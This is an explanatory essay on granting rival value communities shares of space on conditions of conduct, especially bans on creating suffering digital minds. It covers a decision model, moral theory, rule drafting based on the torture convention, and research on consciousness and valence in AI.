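# Granting Rival Value Systems a Share of the Future on Conditions of Conduct

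## What a conditional share is and why it is proposed

A conditional share is a portion of the resources of space that a group with its own values may control as long as it refrains from specified acts. The idea comes from writing on the very long-term future, in which philosophers and researchers ask who would own other planets, stars and galaxies if civilisation spread to them, and what the owners would do there. Some likely owners would want things that others find abhorrent. The usual example is creating minds that suffer, whether in living bodies or as software. A conditional share would give such a group its part of space but not allow it to create those minds.

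A *value system* here means a set of views about what is good or required, together with what its holders would do with resources. A *value community* means the people or other minds who hold a value system and would receive a share on its behalf. It may be as large as a world religion or as small as one person with unusual tastes.

### Who would own the stars

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim sovereignty over celestial bodies but contains no procedure for dividing them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, worries that the rule will become "seizers keepers". Its *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a single country or company with a temporary lead in technology could use it to take unowned resources within the solar system. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests two remedies: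 build an international understanding that such grabs are plainly illegal under the treaty, or assume that the treaty will not hold and design a better regime beforehand. Governments are already taking positions. In November 2026, President Trump asserted an American right to develop and settle the solar system under US law, as Dinner (2026) reported in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*.

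How the future is divided would matter less if everyone ended up wanting the same thing. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that they probably will not. People now agree on the worth of health, wealth and autonomy largely because these serve almost any goal. Once technology supplies them in plenty, small differences in values matter more, and a life built for the most pleasure begins to look very different from one built to satisfy the most preferences. Superintelligent advisers could correct errors of fact and logic, but people who start from different moral premises and reflect in different ways could still reach different conclusions. Many of the essay's early readers expected convergence, and thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and pursuing it. If they are right, there is little need for conditional shares.

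There may also be nothing to share out. *On Owning Galaxies* treats talk of future galactic property as a failure of imagination, because human survival depends on many specific conditions and a superintelligent AI could have many goals that leave no room for people. A reply beneath it agrees that nobody gets anything if AI pursues goals its makers never intended, but argues that an AI that follows its makers' specification might well preserve property rights, so that case is one of several worth considering. Everything that follows concerns that case.

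### Trade between people who disagree about morality

In 2015 the philosopher Toby Ord gave the name *moral trade* to exchanges made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, a vegetarian thinks eating meat is gravely wrong, and a meat-eater cares most about extreme poverty. The meat-eater gives up meat, and in return the vegetarian donates part of her income to a charity for the poor. Each gets a result they consider large for a sacrifice they consider small, so both believe the world has improved.

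Space would greatly increase the scope for such trades. In the essay series that includes *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill imagines a majority with fairly ordinary moral views and a minority of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. The majority turns the Milky Way into a familiar kind of utopia, the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies, and each side gets nearly everything it wanted.

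A 2025 proposal for a "stratified utopia" gives a numerical example of this sort of bargain. A local group mainly values nearby resources, and a group with far-reaching ambitions mainly values distant ones. If the ambitious group gets a fraction *x* of nearby resources and a fraction *y* of distant ones, it scores *x* + 100*y*, and the local group scores 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*). Each group scores 50.5 if they split everything evenly, but 100 if the local group keeps all the nearby resources and the ambitious group takes all the distant ones.

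The trade benefits both sides because neither minds what the other does with its share. Suppose instead that the ambitious group would use the distant galaxies in a way that horrifies the homebodies. We can represent this by subtracting *cy* from the homebodies' score. The full trade now gives them 100 − *c*, and the even split gives them 50.5 − *c*/2. Once *c* passes 99, the homebodies do better to refuse the trade, and the ambitious group loses half of the distant galaxies. A rule that prevented the horrifying use, with only a small loss to the ambitious group, would make the trade worthwhile for both again.

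Critics of the stratified scheme raised this problem immediately. One objected that some people's utopias are worse than nothing according to other people's values, so no division of territory will satisfy both. The scheme's proponent replied that such clashes are rare among the values people actually hold, but conceded that this is a fact about present people and could have been otherwise.

### Why some recipients alarm the others

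Something rare may still happen too often when there are very many settlements. *jordanstone's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that in a galaxy with thousands of independent, technologically advanced colonies, the chance that at least one creates trillions of suffering digital minds is near 100 per cent, provided that digital minds can feel. The figure is a guess, but a simple calculation also gives a high probability. If each of 5,000 colonies independently had a one in a thousand chance of doing this, the chance that at least one would do it is over 99 per cent. Colonies with a common origin and common laws would not be independent, so the true figure could be much lower, or all of them could do it.

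People could cause great suffering without meaning to be cruel. A community that believes justice demands punishment after death might build a place to carry it out. People who love wild nature might seed planets with animals, which would bring starvation and predation. Historians might simulate past centuries in enough detail that the simulated people suffer in the wars. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that a misguided or malevolent civilisation could produce suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. If defenders in space have the advantage over attackers, as many writers on the subject suspect, that civilisation's neighbours might be unable to stop it.

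### Exclusion or free inclusion

Giving the alarming community no share of space, though the obvious response, could exclude it for ever, and the people who impose the exclusion may be mistaken. Forethought points out that modern people are bound to find modern values better than older ones, since the same history produced both the values and the people judging them. Had the Industrial Revolution begun in China, or had the Soviet Union won the Cold War, people might have been equally confident in different values. Exclusion may also wrong the community even if those who impose it are right about its values, because it deprives every member of a share, including those who would never have done what others feared.

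*AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, gives everyone on Earth a claim on space. In the discussion under the announcement, one commenter objected to giving large fractions of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics, and listed Islam first. Excluding Muslims would deny a share to about a quarter of humanity. Another commenter replied that the likely alternative is an all-out struggle over whose beliefs fill the future, and that agreements to live and let live have worked better than most other ways of settling religious conflict. The first commenter's main objection was that dogmatic settlers would waste their share, leaving most of the possible good undone. A conditional share would not solve this problem, because its conditions can forbid atrocities but cannot make anyone use a galaxy well.

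Free inclusion, a share without conditions, has a worse flaw. The other parties would give a community the matter and energy it needs to create suffering on a vast scale, and would promise not to interfere. The victims would have no say in the bargain, since most of them would not exist yet. They also might not protest later. Forethought observes that much past moral progress came about because mistreated groups organised and spoke up for themselves, but a designer could make digital minds that never complain.

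### A limit on acts

The conditional share is meant to avoid both outcomes. The community receives territory and governs it by its own values, subject to a *conduct condition*, a ban on named acts that it must obey to receive and keep the share. The community decides everything the condition doesn't cover.

A conduct condition forbids an act but not the belief that the act is permissible, or even holy, and members may teach that belief to their children. In the 1890s, the United States Congress set a condition of this kind when it offered Utah statehood, requiring the territory's constitution to guarantee toleration of religious sentiment and prohibit plural marriage forever. Such conditions may still change beliefs. Under federal pressure, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against new plural marriages in 1890, and most Mormons today disapprove of the practice. Forethought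 cites the case as evidence that pressure to conform outwardly often changes what people believe. A designer can therefore promise that members won't lose their share because of their beliefs, but not that the condition will leave those beliefs unchanged.

A conditional share is harder to distinguish from a paid agreement to refrain. If a community has the right to do something and its neighbours pay it not to, the price should rise with the strength of their objection, which rewards communities for claiming to want terrible things. Under a conditional share, the community never had a right to the forbidden act, and the size of its share depends on other grounds, such as population or a lottery. In practice, if a community could enlarge its share by wanting something worse, the arrangement is a payment to refrain, even if the parties call it a conditional share. A community strong enough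 to take its share by force will still see the condition as a concession and may ask for something in return.

### Forerunners and current proposals

The earliest related proposal is in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a framework within which people found whatever communities they like and join any that will accept them. A community may impose rules on its members that a liberal state could not impose on its citizens, but it may not attack or conquer other communities or hold members who want to leave. A minimal state enforces those limits. Scott Alexander's essay on the "Archipelago" (2014) describes a similar arrangement in which each group that wants its own society gets an island. A common government prevents war, deals with harms such as pollution that spread between islands, and guarantees that anyone, including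 a child who grows up on an island, can learn about other islands and move to them.

Both schemes rely heavily on the right to leave, which protects people who know they have somewhere else to go. A digital mind that its owner creates and runs on a private computer cannot leave. The space proposals therefore need rules about what owners may do to those inside.

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) would give each human being a separate utopia, which an AI "advocate" would design from what that person would want on reflection. Baseline rules would forbid unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it, and the use of a utopia as a weapon. Other AI systems would check for aggression. Residents could keep everything about their utopia private except the results of agreed tests, such as whether torture is taking place. Thomas Cederborg, the proposal's most persistent critic, replied that a clever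 advocate could do harm while obeying every rule. He also warned that some starting points for negotiation favour people who value hurting others for its own sake, a problem similar to the one that arises when people are rewarded for restraint.

The stratified utopia is a proposal to divide space into shells around the Earth. The centre would be for ordinary human life, minus atrocities such as factory farming, and the outer shells would be for increasingly strange values, up to regions that might contain no conscious beings. The proposal covers who gets which shell in some detail, but includes very little about what would be forbidden there. Its only barriers are firewalls that keep knowledge of the outer shells from reaching the inner ones, and it names no enforcer. It gives such a future about a 5 per cent chance, the product of rough guesses for four premises.

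*AI 2040* goes furthest toward a working arrangement, although it labels its Space Governance Plan "speculative analysis". *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* describes the plan's main design as broad claims on galaxies that holders may trade for assets on Earth, with a set of universal rights. Possible additions include a waiting period before anyone may sell, a reserve of 10 per cent for people who behaved altruistically, and a slower schedule that releases a tenth of the resources now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium. The plan's rules prohibit torture and slavery, and it suggests that every probe carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others.

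The critique would ban the sale of space claims because of what happened in post-Soviet Russia. The state gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but most people sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. For conditional shares, the narrower lesson is that the condition must bind any buyer as firmly as it bound the first owner.

Another critic fears that the plan would commit everyone else to tolerating a dictator. If the United States and China develop advanced AI together and China receives a fraction of the universe to use as it likes, a dictator could hold arbitrary power over as many as 10<sup>52</sup> future people, and the other parties would have signed an enforceable promise to let him. The critic admits that a dictator may have no interest in using resources for anything terrible, but finds the prospect frightening even if the subjects' lives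 are worth living. A rule against torture answers only part of this worry, because a ruler could obey it fully and still govern trillions of people who are not allowed to remove him or leave, and the other parties would have given up their right to object. One defender of *AI 2040* suggested that the rules might include a right of exit, which would address more of the worry but also require more of every community that values obedience or seclusion.

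Anyone who wants to offer conditional shares must first decide whether they work better than exclusion or unconditional inclusion, and by whose standards. The drafters must then define what counts as a suffering mind and ask whether any written rule can bind a party that is cleverer than they are and wants what they forbid. They also need to know how much each value system loses under the rule, how to tell a neutral rule from disguised exclusion, and what they owe a community whose central aim even a neutral rule destroys. Enforcing the rule requires knowing how anyone would detect and respond to a violation many light years away, whether cryptography can prove what a distant computer has run, and how to inspect a simulated world without violating its inhabitants' privacy. If distance makes outside policing unworkable, the designer must consider placing an enforcer inside every settlement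 and ask who could correct its rules afterwards. The designer must also choose what a community should put at risk, through deposits it can forfeit or territory it receives in instalments, so that it has its own reason to comply.

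## Deciding whether a conditional share beats exclusion and free inclusion

The grantors (the parties who divide up space) can estimate what exclusion, free inclusion and a conditional share would each be worth to them. They will judge by their own values, so two grantors may reach different answers about the same community. A small model with invented figures shows which quantities matter.

### A model of the choice

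Let *v* be the value to the grantors of each unit of activity they would permit, and *h* the harm of each unit they would forbid. Left free, the community would spend a fraction *f* of its share on forbidden activity. A rule reduces this, though perhaps not to zero. *Leakage*, or *L*, is the fraction of the forbidden activity that goes on despite the rule, whether because of distance or because outsiders cannot see what a computer is running. Enforcement costs *c*. If the grantors exclude the community, they put its share to the best other use, worth *u*. The options are then worth:

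- free inclusion: (1 − *f*)*v* − *fh*
- conditional share: (1 − *Lf*)*v* − *Lfh* − *c*
- exclusion: *u*

The formula for the conditional share assumes that when the rule stops the community from doing what it prefers, the community does something permitted instead.

Suppose *v* = 1, *h* = 10, *f* = 0.2, *L* = 0.01, *c* = 0.05 and *u* = 0.5. Free inclusion comes to −1.2, exclusion to 0.5 and the conditional share to 0.928. With these figures, even a fairly porous rule is good enough, because the conditional share beats exclusion as long as *L* is below (*v* − *c* − *u*) / [*f*(*v* + *h*)], which is 0.45/2.2, or about 20 per cent.

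The conditional share beats free inclusion when *f*(1 − *L*)(*v* + *h*) is greater than *c*, that is, when the harm the rule prevents is greater than the loss from enforcing it. If a community would spend only a thousandth of its share on forbidden activity, the grantors would lose 0.05 through enforcement to gain about 0.01, so they should include it without conditions. But they may not know *f* in advance, and a community that wants to avoid inspection has an incentive to understate it.

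The results change quickly as *h* rises and everything else stays the same:

| Harm per forbidden unit (*h*) | Free inclusion | Conditional share with 1% leakage | Exclusion | Leakage limit against exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.946 | 0.5 | none |
| 10 | −1.2 | 0.928 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 100 | −19.2 | 0.748 | 0.5 | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | −199.2 | −1.052 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The case for conditions therefore depends on how heavily bads weigh against goods. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) personally estimates, from draft work, that bads such as suffering deserve roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. If *h* took those values, the leakage limit would lie between 20 and 45 per cent. But *h* also depends on a question of fact. As Forethought points out, some bads may take far fewer resources to produce than the goods that would make up for them, so grantors with the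 same moral views could still disagree about *h* by a factor of a hundred.

The result also depends heavily on the invented value of *u*. Setting it at 0.5 assumes the grantors think the community's permitted activities are worth twice as much as anything else they could do with the same resources. But most people prefer their own plans to their neighbours', and if *u* is greater than *v* − *c*, exclusion is the better choice even with no leakage. To defend a low *u*, the grantors would have to count the drawbacks of exclusion against it: the risk of a war, the wrong done to harmless members, and the chance that the excluded community was right about something important.

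### How the answer varies between moral views

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* sorts moral views partly by whether they set a ceiling on how good the future can be, how they combine goods with bads, and how heavily they weigh bads. Each of these affects the choice between a conditional share, exclusion, and free inclusion.

A classical utilitarian adds up happiness, subtracts suffering and gives equal amounts equal weight. On this view, value has no ceiling, and a second happy galaxy is worth as much as the first. Leakage matters relatively little. MacAskill calculates that if 1 per cent of all resources went on carrying out the worst possible threats, the future would lose only 2 percentage points of its value, one for the happiness forgone and one for the suffering caused. The same calculation applies if the suffering comes from leakage.

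Such a grantor has more reason to worry about waste. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the best uses of matter and energy would probably produce far more value than almost any others. If the best use is worth 100 times as much as the community's ordinary life, then *u* = 100 and *v* = 1. A utilitarian who could otherwise have the territory would then exclude the community even if it had never hurt anyone. A utilitarian who could not have the territory should compare the community with whoever else would get it. If that is another ordinary community, *u* is close to *v*, and the burden of enforcement might decide the matter. The utilitarian might also support the grant as part of a trade that brings more territory elsewhere.

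People who give special priority to suffering set *h* much higher. At a weight of 100, MacAskill's 1 per cent makes the whole future negative, because it counts as 100 units of bad against 99 of good. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, asks whether extremely happy lives for 99.999999 per cent of 10<sup>32</sup> people could justify lives full of extreme suffering for the other 10<sup>24</sup>. In the model, that corresponds to leakage of one part in 20 million when *f* = 0.2. Given the other invented figures, anyone who prefers exclusion even at that level must set *h* above about 45 million.

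Some philosophers would object to the subtraction itself. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* describes Clark Wolf's view that happiness has real value but cannot cancel out suffering. Others hold a *lexical* view, on which preventing extreme suffering always comes before any lesser concern. On this view, no finite *h* is high enough, and a conditional share with any leakage is worse than an exclusion that leaves no extreme suffering anywhere.

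Few exclusions would work so well. Suppose that exclusion fails with probability *p*, and that the community then takes its territory by force and does as it likes. Exclusion is now worth (1 − *p*)*u* plus *p* times the value of free inclusion. With *h* = 1,000 and a one in ten chance of failure, this comes to −19.5, far below the −1.05 of a conditional share with 1 per cent leakage. The leakage limit rises from 0.2 per cent to about 10 per cent. As *h* grows, the condition for preferring a conditional share approaches *L* < *p*. A grantor who cares only about suffering should therefore choose whichever arrangement allows less of it, which could be a conditional share. That grantor should also consider what the alternative owners would do, since they may cause suffering too. Ideally, the grantor would leave the territory empty, if anyone could keep it that way.

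*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* objects that a lexical view, which draws a categorical line between extreme suffering and everything else, exposes its holders to philosophical "mugging". A community bargaining with a grantor who holds this view could demand almost anything in return for slightly reducing the chance that it would break the rule.

On a bounded view, the value of the future has an upper limit, and how the view ranks possible futures can depend on when that limit applies. *Joint* aggregation subtracts bads from goods and then applies the limit to the result. *Separate* aggregation applies a limit to the goods, and perhaps another to the bads, before combining them. Suppose a total of *x* counts as *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which never reaches 1. A future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad then scores 0.9 jointly but only 0.41 separately, while a future with 5 units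 of good and no bad scores 0.83 either way. The larger future therefore ranks above the smaller one under joint aggregation but below it under separate aggregation.

Grantors who aggregate goods and bads jointly, and do not weigh bads very heavily, can be generous. Once their own part of space is very good, they gain little from another galaxy and lose little if someone else's galaxy produces some bads. This generosity comes from a strange feature of the view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate by imagining a million galaxies of bads, exactly balanced by goods, plus a single utopia around one star. A joint view with a low upper limit on value can rate this as a mostly great future, even though it still contains the million galaxies of bads.

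Under separate aggregation, grantors can tolerate almost no leakage. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that a utopia around one of the reachable universe's roughly 10<sup>22</sup> stars already gets more than halfway to the ceiling, and that bads count in the same way as goods. One star system of bads then removes more than half of all achievable value, however good everything else is. On their figures, an average galaxy has 500 billion stars. A community that would devote a fifth of one galaxy, or 100 billion stars, to forbidden activity therefore reaches that point at a leakage of one part in 100 billion. These grantors are as strict as many suffering-focused ones, even though they give a unit of suffering no more weight than a unit of happiness.

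Grantors who are unsure which view is right might average them, but the result depends heavily on the scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three views that deserve equal credence. If each view rates extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, two of them rate the worst future at −1 and the third rates it at −10,000. The average worst future is then about 3,334 times as bad as the average best future is good. If the third view is rescaled so that its worst future is also −1, its best future shrinks to 0.0001 and the ratio falls to 1.5. Used as values of *h*, these ratios give leakage limits of 0.07 per cent and 90 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill find both scales implausible, because each would make a view's influence depend on how large the reachable universe turned out to be. Until there is an agreed scale, grantors cannot settle the question by averaging the views.

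### When the compromise fails on both sides

A conditional share can give the community little of what it wants and still fail to prevent the harm the other parties feared. Drug laws are an example. MacAskill notes that most rich countries criminalise the distribution of MDMA and psychedelics, which a minority values highly and which arguably do little harm to society. These laws deprive the people who obey them of something they value, while others take the drugs anyway.

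Suppose, in the model, that 90 per cent of what the community hoped for from its share came from the forbidden activity. Its *retained value*, the fraction it can achieve while obeying the rule, is then 10 per cent. With leakage of 1 per cent, it keeps about 11 per cent of what it wanted, ignoring any gain from redirected resources. If *h* is 1,000, the grantors end up at −1.05, whereas successful exclusion would have given them 0.5. The community still prefers the share to nothing, so its consent is no evidence that the bargain is good for the grantors.

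A broader rule catches more disguised versions of the forbidden act, but it also takes away more of what the community may innocently want. That gives the community more to gain by cheating, so a broader rule may increase the forbidden conduct it was meant to reduce. Compromise works best when the forbidden act matters greatly to the grantors and only slightly to the community.

The share also gives the community resources it could use to make threats. Forethought describes how one party could extort another by credibly committing to do something the other abhors. Grantors with the highest *h* would give up the most to prevent this, so they are the easiest to extort. The model counts a threat that the community carries out as leakage, but omits what the grantors give up to avoid one. If *h* is high enough, they could concede more than the original share.

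### Acts that some people refuse to weigh

Many people would refuse to weigh a mind's torment against benefits at all, because they hold that a *side constraint* forbids certain acts whatever the total harms and benefits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), Larry Alexander and Michael Moore explain that on familiar theories of this kind, a person may not commit such an act even to prevent others from committing more of them.

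On several versions, the constraint does not rule out a grant with known leakage, because it applies to the person who does the wrong, and the grantors torture nobody. They hand over territory and foresee that some of its owners will torture. Alexander and Moore describe one version on which enabling someone else's wrong falls outside the absolute prohibition. On that version, a driver whose family will otherwise die may take terrorists to the place where they will kill a policeman, but may not kill the policeman. Another version prohibits intending an evil but not foreseeing it. On either version, the grantors may weigh the consequences. The same reasoning exempts free inclusion from the constraint, so a believer in side constraints would need another objection to it, such as its terrible results or a duty to protect the victims.

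Some critics of these distinctions argue that foreseeing a result with certainty is no different from intending it. Others argue that the distinctions make it easier for people to evade a rule by redescribing what they do. Grantors who have seen a forecast of the leakage when they sign are in a weak position to answer these objections.

A different kind of side constraint forbids using people as a means without their consent. Whether a grant violates it depends on why the grantors tolerate leakage. If they offer a share to secure peace, and would have the same peace with no leakage, they do not benefit from the victims' suffering. But if they quietly leave a loophole because the community would otherwise refuse to sign, they secure peace by letting minds inside the community suffer. The constraint plausibly forbids that bargain even if the amount of suffering is the same.

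Believers in constraints also disagree about whether constraints hold in a catastrophe. An absolutist would keep to a constraint even if the world would perish as a result. A *threshold* deontologist keeps to it until the consequences of doing so become dire enough, and could accept a leaky grant if exclusion would start a war across the galaxy. Nobody has given a convincing account of where the threshold lies, or why it should be at a thousand lives rather than nine hundred.

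The grantors might defend each share as unlikely to lead to a violation, but the risks add up over thousands of shares, as they do over thousands of colonies. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, discuss a similar puzzle, in which someone may act against each of two people because each is very probably not innocent, although the chance that at least one is innocent is too high to justify acting against both. They answer that constraints protect individuals, not collections of people, so the combined risk does not count. That answer fits people who already exist and face a small risk, but it fits a suffering mind badly, because the mind would exist only if the community broke the rule, and there is no likelier outcome in which it lives unharmed. Low odds for each share are therefore a poor defence, and a believer in side constraints who approves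 the grant has to rely on the difference between enabling a wrong and doing it.

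## Writing a rule against creating suffering minds

These calculations assume that the grantors can say exactly what they forbid. They might start with the rule that no community may create a suffering mind. A criminal lawyer would break this into elements that an accuser must prove separately: what the community did, whether the victim could feel, how bad the victim's state was, and what the community knew or intended. The lawyer would also ask about exceptions. A rule that is too broad on any of these points would forbid innocent activities, while one that is too narrow would leave some victims unprotected.

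### The torture convention as a model

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) defines a closely related offence, torture, as severe physical or mental pain that someone intentionally inflicts on a person for a purpose such as extracting a confession, punishing, intimidating or discriminating. The definition applies only if a public official inflicts the pain, instigates it, or consents or acquiesces to it, and it excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions.

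Much of the UN Convention against Torture would carry over to a rule against creating suffering minds. The word "severe" keeps everyday pain out of the definition. Article 2 rules out war, emergency and superior orders as excuses. Article 4 covers attempts and complicity, so it would apply to a community that had built a simulated hell but not yet switched it on. Article 16 adds a duty to prevent lesser cruelty, so acts outside the narrow definition of the worst offence are not automatically permitted.

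Other elements fail for digital minds. "Inflicted on a person" suggests a victim who exists before the torture begins and whom the law recognises as a person, but a digital mind could come into existence already in agony, as somebody's property. The purposes listed in the article are only examples, but they all concern what a torturer wants from a victim, and someone who simulates a battle out of curiosity wants nothing from the soldiers. Requiring an official's involvement suits a treaty between states, but a private owner with a large computer needs no official's help, and a government that doesn't know about the computer has not acquiesced.

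The exclusion for lawful sanctions would weaken the rule most. A community that governs its own territory writes its own laws, so one that believes in punishment after death could make its hell legal by passing a statute. Article 13 of the United Nations text, which gives victims a right to complain, would not help minds designed never to protest.

### Creating, running, copying and letting evolve

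A mind in storage feels nothing, so the harm begins when someone runs it. A ban on creation alone is too narrow, because a community could buy tormented minds from a neighbour and run those. Copying makes the harm easy to multiply, but a ban on copying or possessing such minds would be too broad. It would stop an archive from keeping a damaged mind switched off, with a backup, in the hope that someone will learn to treat it. Drafters could make running such a mind the main offence, and treat creating or copying one as an attempt when the community intends to run it.

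Suffering that arises through evolution is harder to cover. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) distinguishes between intentional harm, side effects of pursuing other goals, and natural processes that go on without anyone's intervention. If the rule forbids *allowing* suffering minds to exist, a community that finds animals on a planet breaks it immediately unless it kills or redesigns them. But a rule that ignores nature would let a community seed a thousand planets with predators and prey and disclaim responsibility for the results. A rule that forbids starting an evolutionary process, but doesn't require anyone to stop one already under way, avoids both problems. It would also cover someone who runs evolution in software and waits for minds to appear. Grantors who care only about suffering will find the distinction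 between starting a process and failing to stop one arbitrary, since the animals on the found planet suffer just as much.

### Who can be a victim

The rule should protect anything that can feel, whatever it is made of. That wording takes sides in a dispute over what can be conscious. *Computational functionalism* is the view that a system is conscious if it performs the right computations, in a brain or on a chip, while others believe that consciousness requires a living body or a soul. A community that held the second view could run a simulated hell in good faith, convinced that nobody was in it.

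The most systematic test for consciousness in AI starts from functionalism. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived 14 "indicators" from several scientific theories of consciousness. One of these theories holds that a system is conscious of information when it broadcasts that information to many of its specialised parts. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) reports that they found that no system at the time had more than a few of the indicators, but that engineers could probably build most of them with existing techniques. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a 2025 follow-up argued that the method could also accommodate theories that reject functionalism.

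The philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues judge whether an animal can feel pain by using markers, many of them behavioural, such as whether it tends its wounds or gives up a reward to avoid pain. Birch warns that such markers are weaker evidence in a system trained on human writing, which can imitate what it has read. Keeling and colleagues (2024) found that several language models gave up points in a game to avoid pain that the instructions only described. A similar sacrifice by a crab would be better evidence that it can feel pain.

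Both methods produce evidence that comes in degrees, but a rule needs a cut-off. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) groups the indicators and other evidence into five dimensions relevant to welfare, then attaches duties that begin at thresholds or grow by degrees. Grantors could borrow that design, but they would still have to decide where duties begin and how fast they grow. If the rule covers any system that might conceivably feel, the community must give up ordinary computing, because nobody can be certain that a chess program feels nothing. A rule that covers only systems shown to feel may never protect a digital mind, since probably no behavioural result could establish that a model experiences anything, as Berg and Kaiser (2026) accept in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*.

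### How bad, and for how long

A ban on creating any mind that will suffer would forbid having children, since every child will have fevers and disappointments and will probably grieve one day. Limiting the ban to severe suffering doesn't fully solve the problem. If one ordinary life in 10,000 includes an episode of extreme agony, a settlement with a million births would violate the rule about a hundred times through bad luck alone. The drafters therefore have to consider how likely and how avoidable the suffering is, as well as how bad.

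They also have to choose between judging moments and judging lives. Let *s*(*t*) be how good or bad a mind's experience is at time *t*, with negative numbers for bad experience. An intensity test finds a violation if *s*(*t*) falls below some level −*k*, perhaps for longer than a set time. A whole-life test adds up *s*(*t*) over the life and finds a violation if the total is negative. Three invented lives, with *k* = 50 and no minimum duration, show how the tests disagree:

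| Life | Intensity test | Whole-life total |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years at +5, except for one day at −80 | violation | about +400, allowed |
| 80 years at −2 throughout | allowed | −160, violation |
| One year at −80, then 40 years at +5 | violation | +120, allowed |

The first life could belong to a contented person who once had a kidney stone, and the intensity test is too broad if her parents would break the rule by having her. Requiring the suffering to last a minimum time would fix this. The second life is one of long, mild misery, and the intensity test would allow a community to create a trillion such lives. The third life shows the main weakness of the whole-life test, which would allow a community to torture a mind for a year if later happiness made up for it.

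The whole-life test has other weaknesses. Its result can't be settled until the mind dies, so the owner of a mind that might live for a million years can always claim that later happiness will make up for its suffering. The result also depends on what counts as one life. If someone copies a happy sixty-year-old, torments the copy for an hour and deletes it, the copy's life looks excellent overall if it includes the sixty years the copy remembers. And the test assumes that happiness can cancel suffering, which people with lexical views deny.

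An intensity test suits a conduct condition better. An inspector can apply it to a single moment, and people with very different values can agree about extreme suffering more easily than about whether a stranger's life is worth living. Outsiders might, for example, wrongly judge life in a strict monastery to be bad on balance. Any time limit should count time as the victim experiences it, because a mind running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through about six weeks in an hour.

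### What researchers can measure

Both tests require a measure of *valence*, how good or bad an experience feels. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three recent attempts to find *functional* valence in language models, meaning states that play the role of pleasure and pain whether or not the model feels anything.

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic recorded a model's internal activity as it read stories about 171 emotions. The main dimension along which the patterns varied correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Ren and colleagues asked 56 models which of two conversations had made them happier. They found that models with the option to leave tended to end the kinds of conversation they rated badly, though the link was much weaker in some models. Han and colleagues trained a small model to find rewards in a maze. The internal pattern that distinguished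 success from failure in the maze also distinguished right from wrong answers in mathematics.

Williams agrees that the three teams found states that can be positive or negative, vary in strength and respond predictably to events. But a belief about somebody's mood, or an actor's grasp of a part, would have the same features. Sofroniew's patterns were the same whether the emotion belonged to the model's own character, the user or a person in a story. None of the teams tested whether a model would act to change its own internal state, as a person takes a painkiller for a headache.

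Four weeks later, Berg and Kaiser published a test of this kind. They injected a pattern associated with negative emotions into one model's internal activity and gave the model a tool that would clear it. The model used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns when the negative pattern was at full strength and 21 per cent when it was at half strength, compared with 4 to 5 per cent for a positive pattern and about 7 per cent for a random one. The model showed little tendency to give itself the positive pattern.

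Another of their experiments makes it less likely that the state belongs to the model the way a pain belongs to a person. The researchers injected a pattern while a model processed text about one of two meaningless "zones", then asked it to choose between them. Five of the seven models tended to favour a zone they associated with the positive pattern, even though the visible text was identical in every condition. In the three models tested further, the effect was about as large when the text described a visit by someone called Maya. The pattern seems to work more like a zone's reputation than a memory of having felt good there. Tagliabue and colleagues (2026), whose work the paper cites, provide some evidence on the other side. In 25 models, they found a pain-related pattern that responded to harm aimed at the model but not to harm aimed at the user.

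Preferences are easier to observe, but their link to welfare is uncertain. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, found that models' stated preferences often matched their choices in a virtual environment. But small changes to the set-up altered the responses, and the researchers were unsure whether they had measured welfare at all. None of these methods puts a model's bad states and human pain on a common scale, which an intensity threshold would require. They also depend on close access to the system, which a community may refuse for its private simulations.

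### What the community knew or intended

A rule that copied the word "intentionally" from the torture convention would not cover the historians who simulate a war for accuracy and regret the soldiers' pain. It would also not cover *mindcrime*, the mistreatment of conscious minds inside a computation, often as a by-product of another task. For example, an AI might predict how people will behave by modelling them in such detail that the models can feel. Any suffering would be unintended and perhaps unnoticed.

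Criminal law has lower standards of fault. A *reckless* party knows about a serious risk and goes ahead without good reason, while a *negligent* party should have known about it. A recklessness standard would cover the historians if someone had warned them, but not a community that sincerely believes software cannot feel. A negligence standard could cover that community too, but only by treating the grantors' theory of consciousness as one every sensible person should accept. Attaching a list of indicators of sentience to the grant would be fairer. Each recipient would agree in advance to treat any system with a certain number of them as able to feel, whatever the recipient privately believed.

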